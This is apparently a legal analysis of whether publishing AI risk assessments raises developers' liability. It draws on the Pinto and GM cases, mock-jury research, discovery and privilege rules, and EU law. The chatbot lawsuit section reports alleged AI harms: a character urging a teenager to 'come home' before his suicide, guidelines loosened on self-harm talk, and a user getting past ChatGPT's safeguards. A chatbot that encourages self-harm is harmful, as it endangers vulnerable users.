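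Ford had a better complaint about the exclusion of statistics from Washington State, which it offered to show that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to injure or kill people by fire. The judge excluded them, and Tamura agreed, because they covered few Pinto fires, came from unreliable field reports and included later, modified cars. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005), an ethicist's paper on blame and liability, reports broader figures from Schwartz. Each year the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars on the road, compared with 7.3 for all compacts and subcompacts. A separate analysis put the Pinto's rate of fatal fires in rear-end collisions about 22% above that of comparable cars, though these included the Volkswagen Beetle, which has its engine in the back and its fuel tank in the front. The Pinto seems to have been about as safe as its competitors overall,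 and possibly worse in the kind of crash that killed Gray.

An Indiana jury did hear such comparisons, after prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide because three young women had burned to death in a Pinto in 1978. *Is Pinto Criminal?* (Epstein, 1980) reports that the court moved the trial some 50 miles because local feeling was so strong. The jurors acquitted Ford, but that doesn't show that the same statistics would have won *Grimshaw* for Ford, because the Indiana charge was narrower and the prosecutors had to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

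People still repeat the myth even though it has been corrected. The AGSM handout presents the calculation and then states, "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto." A columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto repeated the exploding-Pinto story while writing about Toyota, and retracted it after a Ford manager got in touch. Future jurors may well have heard the same story, so a defendant that has published a risk estimate has to consider what they believe about the Pinto as well as what the law reports record.

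### Anderson v. General Motors

A 1999 verdict against General Motors resembles the myth more closely. A Los Angeles jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), calls this the largest punitive award ever in a personal injury case and attributes it partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes.

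The plaintiffs relied on a memo that Edward Ivey, a GM engineer, had written in 1973. Ivey assumed that up to 500 people a year died in GM cars in accidents with fuel fires, valued each death at $200,000, and divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on the road:

500 × $200,000 ÷ 41,000,000 ≈ $2.40 per car.

Ivey described the $2.40 as what the deaths were costing General Motors, whereas the Ford memo compared costs to society as a whole with the cost of a federal requirement. This made Ivey's figure much easier to present as the most the company thought worth spending to stop its customers from burning to death.

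The memo was not the only reason for the size of the verdict. According to Overlawyered, the plaintiffs persuaded the judge to bar GM from telling the jury that a drunk driver had caused the crash and gone to prison for it, or that the Malibu had a better safety record than the average car of its time. Danley notes that the punitive damages later fell to around $1 billion. Even so, *Anderson* is better evidence than *Grimshaw* that jurors will punish a company for a calculation, because the *Anderson* jury actually saw one.

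### How mock jurors treat risk analysis

Viscusi tested the idea by giving almost 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of car accident cases and asking what damages they would award. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits and decided against it. Participants awarded punitive damages more often in those versions. They also awarded more when the company had put a higher value on each life, even though a higher value makes a company more willing to pay for safety. One plausible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. A juror who has just read that a company values a life at $3 million may treat that as a minimum.

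If real juries behave this way, companies face contradictory legal demands. Under the usual test for negligence, including Judge Hand's formula, a company is negligent if it omitted a precaution that was worth its cost. California's risk-benefit test for defective designs goes further because once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A company therefore needs this comparison at trial but risks punishment if it made one beforehand. Viscusi later partly attributed General Motors' failure to deal with faulty ignition switches, which led to a large recall in 2014, to the courts' hostility toward risk analysis. That is his interpretation, and a company may neglect safety for many other reasons.

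Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2000), from the same research, bears more directly on catastrophic risk. Mock jurors misapplied the rules of negligence, and made especially large errors when the probability of harm was low and the potential loss was large. State judges who considered similar cases did better, and were less inclined to think that any risk above zero was unacceptable. Judges decide claims under California's Unfair Competition Law without a jury, so jurors' errors should mainly affect injury suits.

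Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost. The size of the awards varied with how the lawyers presented the analysis, which suggests that a defendant can influence the reaction. Clearer jury instructions seemed less promising, because participants in a second experiment could not or would not follow model instructions for calculating punitive damages.

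In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun replied that Viscusi's result should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Pinto. MacCoun himself wrote, nine years after Schwartz's article, that Ford had rejected an $11 change to the Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis. Viscusi's participants may have been reacting to the same story, in which case the experiment measured their beliefs about the Pinto as much as a general dislike of cost-benefit analysis.

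In an earlier experiment, Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie described a railroad's safety decision to two groups and told only one that an accident had followed. The group told about the accident judged the risk more harshly. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards: Failures of a Social Science Case for Change*, Lempert rejected the argument that such results justified taking punitive damages decisions away from juries.

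The experiments support the claim that a written trade-off between lives and money can anger ordinary people, but they are a poor guide to how much that anger would add to an actual verdict. Participants filled in a survey individually, whereas real jurors listen to witnesses from both sides and have to persuade one another. The follow-up came from the same researcher, so it is not an independent replication. Funding is also an issue. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research by Viscusi and others because Exxon, the defendant in the case, had paid for part of it.

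Hindsight bias could even make publication useful to a defendant. After a disaster, jurors will tend to think anyone could have seen it coming. If the developer published a careful estimate beforehand and outside experts examined it at the time, that estimate is better evidence of how the risk looked then than anything the developer's witnesses say later. This helps the developer only if the estimate was low and well supported.

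### Punitive damages and their limits

Grimshaw could prove malice more easily than a plaintiff could in California today. Ford asked the trial judge to require clear and convincing evidence of malice. The judge refused, and the Court of Appeal agreed, so Grimshaw had to show only that malice was more likely than not. In 1987 the legislature adopted the standard Ford had asked for and also required proof of despicable conduct when the defendant did not intend to injure anyone.

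The core of the test is still conscious disregard of other people's safety. The defendant must have known the "probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. Ford objected that the trial judge had told the jury to consider "possible" results. It argued that this would make nearly every design decision look malicious, because a safer design is almost always possible. Tamura agreed that the rule should refer to the probability of injury, but did not think the wording had affected the outcome. Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injuries were a virtual certainty and that Ford's management knew it.

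Gray's family received $559,680 but no punitive damages, because California does not allow punitive damages in a wrongful death claim by the victim's heirs. A victim's estate can seek them, but only if the victim survived the injury, however briefly, or lost property before dying. Gray lived for three days, so her estate could have sued, but her family brought only their own claim. If a catastrophe killed most of its victims immediately, this rule could remove a large share of the potential punitive damages.

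When courts set punitive damages, they consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how large the compensation is, and how rich the defendant is. Ford had a net worth of $7.7 billion, and the $3.5 million it had to pay Grimshaw was less than 0.05% of that. gbw.law's *Products Liability*, a paper from a plaintiffs' law firm, explains that California plaintiffs must now present evidence of the defendant's finances, since an award should be large enough to deter the company but proportionate to what it can pay. California also does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so a developer would have to pay them itself.

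The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. Since *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court has required courts to compare a punitive award with the reprehensibility of the conduct, the harm to the plaintiff and the civil penalties for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that where the compensation is substantial, an equal punitive award may be the most a court can allow. Grimshaw's original punitive award was 44 times his compensation, and the reduced award was 1.4 times.

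These ratios allow proportionally larger punitive damages in small cases. In one, Ford had concealed a used car's history of transmission repairs, and a jury awarded the buyers $17,811.60 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The California Supreme Court held that judges could consider that Ford did the same to other customers, but could not use one couple's lawsuit to strip the company of all its profits from the practice. After a disaster with $10 billion in compensation, by contrast, a court might allow at most another $10 billion in punitive damages, which many developers could not pay anyway.

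*State Farm* also bars courts from punishing a defendant for conduct unlike the conduct that harmed the plaintiff. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), jurors may consider the danger to other people when deciding how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for injuring them. So if a company publishes warnings about many dangers and its AI agent empties someone's bank account, its finding about biological weapons should add little or nothing to the punitive damages.

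### An AI risk assessment in front of a jury

An AI developer's risk report resembles the Pinto memo as people remember it. After a catastrophe, a plaintiff's lawyer could tell the jury that the company had estimated the chance of mass death, weighed it against the benefits, and proceeded. Viscusi's experiments suggest that many jurors would want to punish the company for that. Publishing the report might not protect the company, since people came to regard Ford's memo as a guilty secret even though Ford had prepared it for the government.

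The legal test fits an AI developer's risk estimate less well than the Pinto story does. A Pinto was very unlikely to burn on any given trip, but Ford planned to sell so many that, at 7 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, some deaths were practically certain. By contrast, if a developer estimates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in the coming year, a catastrophe is very unlikely, and the developer's lawyers would argue that mass death was not a "probable" consequence of releasing the model. The plaintiff would reply that a 0.1% chance of killing a million people equals 1,000 expected deaths, and that a company that accepts such a risk is disregarding other people's safety by any ordinary standard. That argument has moral force, but Tamura's emphasis on probability favors the developer.

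The comparison with Ford is closer for common, less severe harms. A developer that reports that its model helps with fraud and then offers the model to millions of people can expect some of them to use it for fraud.

Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity is closer to what a juror would call probable. But it covers AI in general, including other companies' models, much as the Ford memo covered American cars generally. A plaintiff would need evidence connecting the estimate to the model that caused the injury.

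Most published assessments also lack the specific remedy, price and recommendation to wait that made exhibit 125 so useful to Grimshaw. Developers describe the risks they found and the safeguards they adopted, but they have little reason to publish which safeguards they rejected and how much money they saved. An AI equivalent of exhibit 125 would more likely be an internal message proposing to delay a filter for six months because it uses too much computing power. Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in its bioweapons filters comes closer to exhibit 125 than a general risk estimate does. To win punitive damages, though, a plaintiff would still have to prove that someone with real authority knew the filters were off and consciously left them off.

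The California statute gives some support to the opposite reading, that publication protects a developer. A plaintiff can qualify for punitive damages by proving fraud instead of malice, and the statute's definition of fraud includes intentionally concealing a material fact in order to deprive someone of property or legal rights, or otherwise injure them. A developer that accurately publishes a dangerous test result has a strong answer to that charge. Publication also gives customers, regulators and competitors a chance to respond, which makes it harder to portray the company as indifferent to what happens to them.

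However, being open about a risk is not a defense against a finding of malice. A jury might admire a company's candor if it had added a cheap and effective filter, but consider the same candor brazen if the company had knowingly released its model without that filter.

Viscusi's experiments also don't show which of the two readings is right. They compared companies that had analyzed a risk with companies that had not, whereas an AI developer that has already tested its model must choose whether to publish the results. Ford had not published its crash tests or exhibit 125, but Grimshaw's lawyers showed the jury both.

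## Discovery: whether keeping a risk assessment private keeps it out of court

Plaintiffs usually get documents like Ford's crash tests through discovery, the pre-trial stage when each side can compel the other to provide relevant documents and testimony. A developer that keeps its risk assessment private will normally have to produce it in discovery too. The main legal advantage of keeping the assessment private is a better chance of ending the lawsuit before discovery starts.

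### What discovery reaches

A plaintiff can demand documents, send written questions and examine employees under oath. In federal court, discovery covers anything relevant to a claim or defense, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. In a suit over an AI model, it could include drafts of the system card, logs of safety tests, chat messages between the engineers who ran them, and a memo from a researcher who opposed the release. The drafts may be more useful to the plaintiff than the published version. If a risk was "moderate" in a draft and "low" in the final text, the plaintiff's lawyer will ask who changed the word and why.

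Plaintiffs can also subpoena outsiders, such as an evaluator that has seen a developer's non-public data. A state attorney general can often demand documents before suing, and California and OpenAI are already disputing how the company answered such demands.

A company cannot refuse to hand over a risk assessment in discovery just because it is confidential. A judge can restrict who reads a sensitive document, sometimes to the lawyers alone, but the plaintiff can still use it to build a case. A company also cannot safely delete its records once it expects a lawsuit. If it destroys messages to keep them from its opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company.

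AI developers have already had to hand over candid internal writing. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawyers questioned the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever about a 52-page memo he wrote for its independent directors in 2023, in which he accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. Sutskever testified that he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Authors suing Meta for copyright infringement obtained messages in which employees worried about downloading pirated books. Neither suit was about physical harm, but the same discovery rules would apply to messages about a failed safety test.

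Discovery is expensive even if it turns up nothing damaging. *Brief of Amici Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Uber in a dispute over privileged documents, notes that companies often have to produce millions or tens of millions of pages. In one older case, IBM had 90 days to produce 17 million pages. It hired reviewers and stationed a lawyer in the document room, but still handed over 1,138 privileged documents by mistake. The Chamber represents businesses and has an interest in stressing the burden, but the burden is real and gives a defendant a strong reason to settle once a judge has let the case go ahead.

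### Getting as far as discovery

A defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. In federal court, those facts must make the claim plausible, and a bare assertion that the company "knew its product was dangerous" doesn't count. Federal judges often pause discovery until they rule, so the plaintiff has to make a plausible case without seeing the company's files.

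Publication makes the most difference when a judge decides whether to dismiss the complaint. Suppose two developers run the same test on similar models and learn that each model could help a criminal make a particular toxin. One developer publishes the result and the other files it away. Criminals then use each model to make the toxin and poison people. A victim suing the first developer can quote the result in the complaint, along with its date and the safeguards the developer said were in place. A victim suing the second can allege only that the developer probably ran such a test and probably got a worrying result. If the judge dismisses that complaint, the victim never sees the result. If the judge lets it proceed, the second developer has to produce the result and loses most of the benefit of having kept it private.

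The second victim can still draw on other material. They can quote competitors' publications about similar models to show that the harm was foreseeable. The federal rules also allow a plaintiff to allege knowledge in general terms, although the claim as a whole must still be plausible. Police may have found the criminal's chat logs, a former employee may have talked to a journalist, and documents from an earlier lawsuit may be public. In California's state courts, a plaintiff can send document requests ten days after serving the lawsuit, without waiting for a ruling on whether the complaint is good enough.

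Silence protects a developer better against claims of deception. A plaintiff who alleges fraud in federal court must specify which statement was false, when the company made it and why it was false. That is harder to do if the company has given no public assurances.

A plaintiff can also use a published assessment to decide what to ask for. This matters because judges can narrow requests that are too broad. In *Granberry v. Jet Blue Airways* (2005), the airline faced having to produce more than 1,700 documents, and the court told the two sides to try to agree on a narrower request. A plaintiff who has read Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapons filters were off for some contractor traffic could ask for the logs of those exchanges and the messages in which employees first reported the gap. A judge would be unlikely to find that request too broad.

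### The privilege for self-criticism

A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence. Companies have long argued that they need one for candid reviews of their own failings, because employees will stop writing down criticism if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read it.

The argument first succeeded for hospitals. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death, the federal District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order the hospital to produce the minutes of meetings where its doctors had reviewed the case. The judge reasoned that doctors would not criticize one another constructively if their remarks could end up in a malpractice suit, and that patients would suffer. A plaintiff could overcome this qualified privilege by showing exceptional need.

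Courts have been less willing to protect corporate safety reviews. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a Hawaiian cruise ship, injured his back in 1988 when he slipped on oil that he said had leaked from a defective mooring fitting. When he asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee, the company claimed a privilege for "self-critical analysis" and gave him only heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings. The trial judge accepted the claim, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reversed the judge's decision and ordered a new trial. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, so its rulings matter to most leading AI developers.

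The judges doubted that disclosure would end routine safety reviews, since companies conduct them to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. They thought it "perverse" to assume that fear of a hypothetical lawsuit would discourage the assessments meant to prevent it. They also saw no reason to expect that such reviews were always confidential, because there is little point in collecting information about hazards and then keeping it secret. They pointed out that a privilege would make it almost impossible for injured customers to prove the malice needed for punitive damages.

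As evidence, the Ninth Circuit observed that carmakers had kept testing their cars despite the Pinto memo, which the court believed had led to the punitive damages in *Grimshaw*. The jury in that case never saw the memo, but the court's mistake doesn't undermine its point, because carmakers also believed the memo had led to the damages. A bigger weakness is that the judges mainly considered whether companies would stop reviewing safety, when a company can also continue its reviews but make them less candid.

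*Dowling* did not settle whether two kinds of document are protected. One is a post-accident investigation, where the judges thought fear of disclosure was more likely to stifle candor. Lower courts have disagreed about whether to protect these. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes a case in which a judge protected the analysis and recommendations in an Amtrak accident report. The court in *Granberry v. Jet Blue Airways*, however, refused to protect the airline's incident reports.

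The other is an assessment that the government requires. The Ninth Circuit suggested that it might be unfair to make a company write a damaging account of itself and then hand it to its opponent. California's courts have rejected that argument. Vibeke Cloud, a finance executive at Litton Industries, sued for sex discrimination after losing a promotion, and asked for the critical reviews of its employment practices that Litton had to write as a federal contractor. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Court of Appeal ordered Litton to produce them. Only the legislature can create a privilege in California, and it had not created one for these reviews. It had protected some hospital peer reviews by statute, which showed that it could create such a privilege when it wanted to.

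*Cloud* probably matters more than *Dowling* for an injury suit against an AI developer, because federal courts follow state privilege law when state law governs the claim, as it does for negligence and product liability. Under California law, a developer could not withhold a safety assessment merely because it was self-critical, whether the assessment was voluntary or required by statute. The legislature could change this, and some statutes make certain safety reports inadmissible.

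### Putting lawyers in charge

A company might instead try to bring its safety work under the protections for legal advice. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a filter failed, the plaintiff may not be able to ask about that conversation, but can still ask the engineer whether the filter failed.

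The most encouraging recent case for companies is the Ninth Circuit's *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025). Frankie Greer sued the county over serious injuries he suffered in its jail, and asked for the reports of an internal board that had reviewed 12 deaths in custody. Four commanders and the sheriff's chief legal adviser sat on the board. The trial judge ordered the county to produce the reports because the board also dealt with training and policy. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed, holding that the board's primary purpose was legal advice, which includes advice on how to avoid future liability. Greer had settled by then and news organizations were trying to publish the reports, so the judges ordered everyone to return or destroy their copies.

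Judge Koh dissented. She pointed out that some of the reports did not record a lawyer attending, and argued that the county should have produced the rest of the material with any legal advice blacked out. She also voted to rehear the case, but the Ninth Circuit refused in August 2025.

An AI developer could set up a similar board to review serious incidents. To claim the privilege, however, it would have to argue that the board's reviews were mainly about liability, after telling the public that they were about safety. San Diego County had to make the same argument about its board in *Greer*. California's State Auditor had criticized that board for concentrating on lawsuits at the expense of inmates' health. The board did not review deaths from natural causes, about half of all deaths in the jails, partly because they carried little legal risk. The Ninth Circuit used the auditor's criticism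 as evidence that the board's purpose was legal, which helped the county win.

The developer would also have to limit who read the results. The San Diego reports went only to the legal adviser's office and the State Auditor, and a statute provided that showing them to the auditor did not waive the privilege. A developer that gives its assessment to an outside evaluator may have no such statute to rely on. The developer's engineers also need the test results to fix the model, and a report that circulates widely as an engineering document looks less like legal advice.

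Capital One ran into a similar problem after a 2019 data breach. The bank's law firm oversaw an investigation by Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, and the bank claimed that Mandiant's report was work product. According to Sidley's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the magistrate judge found that it would have commissioned the report even with no prospect of a lawsuit. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* adds that the bank had shared the report with an outside accountant, which the court treated as a sign that the report served purposes other than litigation. A district judge upheld the magistrate judge's order to produce the report, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

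The tests a developer runs before releasing a model are even harder to protect from discovery than Mandiant's report, because nobody has been hurt yet, no particular lawsuit is expected, and the developer may have promised the tests in its own frontier safety framework. Having a lawyer supervise the tests would not change why the company runs them. A lawyer's separate memo on what the results mean for the company's liability should be privileged, but the results should not.

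The rule against using later safety improvements to prove negligence only partly protects a developer, because courts have often admitted evidence of the investigation that led to the improvement. If a developer replaces a faulty filter after an accident, the plaintiff may still be able to show the jury the engineers' report on why the old one failed. The rule also governs only what can be used at trial, so the plaintiff may be able to obtain records of the new filter in discovery.

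### Whether fear of discovery changes what people write

General Motors is the best-documented example of a company trying to control the language of its safety records. In a January 2008 presentation for engineers, it listed "judgment words" to avoid in reports. Some were absurd, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included ordinary engineering words such as "defect", "dangerous", "failure" and "safety". Employees were supposed to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defective".

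The slides became public in May 2014 as an attachment to *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). GM admitted failing to report a defective ignition switch on time. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. GM paid a $35 million penalty, recalled nearly 2.2 million cars in the United States and agreed to train its employees to disregard this kind of advice.

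Fear of litigation clearly influenced the presentation. GM warned its engineers that others could take their words out of context and showed them damaging extracts from memos by Ford and DaimlerChrysler employees. A plaintiff's lawyers had used the DaimlerChrysler memo at trial.

Some of the advice was sensible. GM preferred a report that the wipers "would run for 3-4 seconds and then quit" to one that said "this is a lawsuit waiting to happen", and an engineer trying to fix the wipers would too. But an engineer who is discouraged from writing "safety" or "defect" will struggle to tell managers that a problem is urgent. David Friedman, the regulator's acting head, made this criticism when he announced the settlement, calling such words essential for reporting a suspected problem up the chain of command (Friedman, 2014, *GM Consent Order Press Conference*).

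Several GM employees went further and took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any, according to GM's own investigation, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The investigators never found an order against taking notes, according to Boosting Learning (2014), a blog that reproduced news coverage of the findings. Employees had apparently inferred what the lawyers would want, and a legal privilege might not have reassured them.

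It is less clear that any of this delayed the recall. Friedman said only that the training could have made GM's problems worse. Jennings (2016) quotes GM's investigators on another cause: engineers had classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue because they did not understand its connection to the airbags, so they decided whether to fix it based on cost. Still, the slides give some support to Viscusi's view that the courts' hostility to risk analysis contributed to the failure, since GM was using other companies' courtroom embarrassments in its training.

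Fear of lawsuits may have made GM's employees less frank, but a lawsuit also helped to expose the defect. GM had been investigating for years why airbags in the Chevrolet Cobalt sometimes failed to deploy. Jennings recounts that the answer came from a lawsuit by the family of a young woman who had died in a Cobalt. The family's investigator took two ignition switches apart and compared them, which GM had not done.

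Google is the closest known parallel among AI developers. In the government's antitrust case over its search engine, a federal judge criticized the company in 2024 for training employees to avoid creating unhelpful evidence and for failing to preserve internal chats. The case shows that an AI developer's lawyers can influence what employees write down, but the training concerned competition law and isn't evidence that AI safety researchers have held back. No word list for AI safety work is known, but that isn't very reassuring, because GM's took six years to become public.

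In the GM case, the company told its engineers to write internal reports as if a newspaper might print them. This weakens the argument that publishing is what exposes a company to trouble over its wording. A developer that stopped publishing would still have the same reason to worry about its employees' messages. It could reduce that worry by writing less, but its engineers would then have less written information to work from.

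### Disclosure in Europe

European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to a company's files than American courts do, so an unpublished assessment has been more likely to stay private there. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive narrows this difference for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm or damage to private property, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

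Under the directive, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. This disclosure is narrower than American discovery, but a published system card could help a claimant in much the same way, by making the claim plausible enough to get the order.

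If the manufacturer then fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

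A developer with an unpublished safety test may therefore have to choose between producing it and being presumed to have sold a defective product. A developer that never ran the test would have nothing to produce, and might have little evidence to rebut a presumption of defect.

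## Injury suits over chatbots: product defects, warnings and safety-testing records

Several American lawsuits blame chatbots for suicides and shootings, and they are starting to show how courts treat AI companies' safety records in injury cases. The plaintiffs' best evidence concerns the specific danger that led to the injury, such as a system's alert about one person's messages. A published assessment of catastrophic risk is much less useful to them, and a judge might well keep it from the jury.

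### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using the Character.AI app in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and Sewell spent much of his time with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after the character asked him to "come home" to her.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had built an earlier language model called LaMDA. She claimed that the app was defective and that the defendants had been negligent, had failed to warn her, and had deceived users into thinking the characters were real.

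The most useful safety records came from Google. Garcia alleged that the company had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that its employees had worried users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. For the second claim, her complaint quoted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 academic paper that Google researchers co-wrote.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. Under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to take precautions. Conway found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew the risks, and held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged such a duty.

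Google's knowledge mattered even more to the claim that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so the constructive knowledge that was enough in *Borel* would be insufficient. Google denied knowing of any wrongdoing. Conway held that the alleged internal reports, together with the employees' research into the dangers of Google's models, could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

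Garcia could quote some of that research before discovery because it was public. The researchers had described how people may treat a program as someone who means what it says, which was almost exactly the danger she was suing over.

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. If a higher court accepts the free-speech argument, many of these claims could fail regardless of what the company knew or published.

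In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, the defendants agreed to settle it and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC17 News could not immediately obtain the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, calls it an agreement "in principle". According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or seek to reopen the case.

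A settlement sets no precedent, and Conway's ruling does not bind other judges. She also had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she never decided what Google knew. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release the model ahead of a Google product.

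The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened. They also rely on OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Earlier versions, they say, required the models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but a 2024 version required them to keep the conversation going. Because OpenAI published successive versions, the Raines have a dated record of what they call a weakened safeguard.

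OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she opened another.

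McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 suits in federal court in California, filed by survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the provincial government. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 of them on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that the province filed its suit in September.

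The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees reviewed the account, thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat, and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. If the plaintiffs can prove the employees made this recommendation, it will be far stronger evidence than a system card, because it concerned the person who went on to kill.

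Even so, OpenAI could win. In general, California law does not require a company to protect people from a third party unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the third party. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games. If the judge accepts either argument, the plaintiffs could lose even if they prove that OpenAI foresaw violence.

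After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. The plaintiffs could offer the letter as an admission, but his regret does not by itself show that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert the police.

OpenAI is also using its own records. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, the company says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers suggest that the safeguards often worked, but a plaintiff could argue that so many refusals to one person gave OpenAI plenty of notice that something was wrong.

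OpenAI has also argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). While that request was pending, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on December 3 that OpenAI could not keep the shooter's conversations under a blanket seal. She allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). She noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The ruling concerned chat logs, but it shows that records a company never meant to publish can become public long before a trial.

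### Florida v. OpenAI

In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), filed in June, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and Altman of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state asks the court to stop the practices and hold Altman personally liable for what it calls his disregard for human life. California sued OpenAI separately in November.

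Florida relies heavily on assurances, quoting OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and objecting to posts that tell parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It also complains that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a large farm and a tamale business do not mention that it can make mistakes. Like Garcia, Florida could make its most confident allegations about material the public could already read. It makes its allegations about public statements "upon personal knowledge" and all others "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but cannot yet vouch for them.

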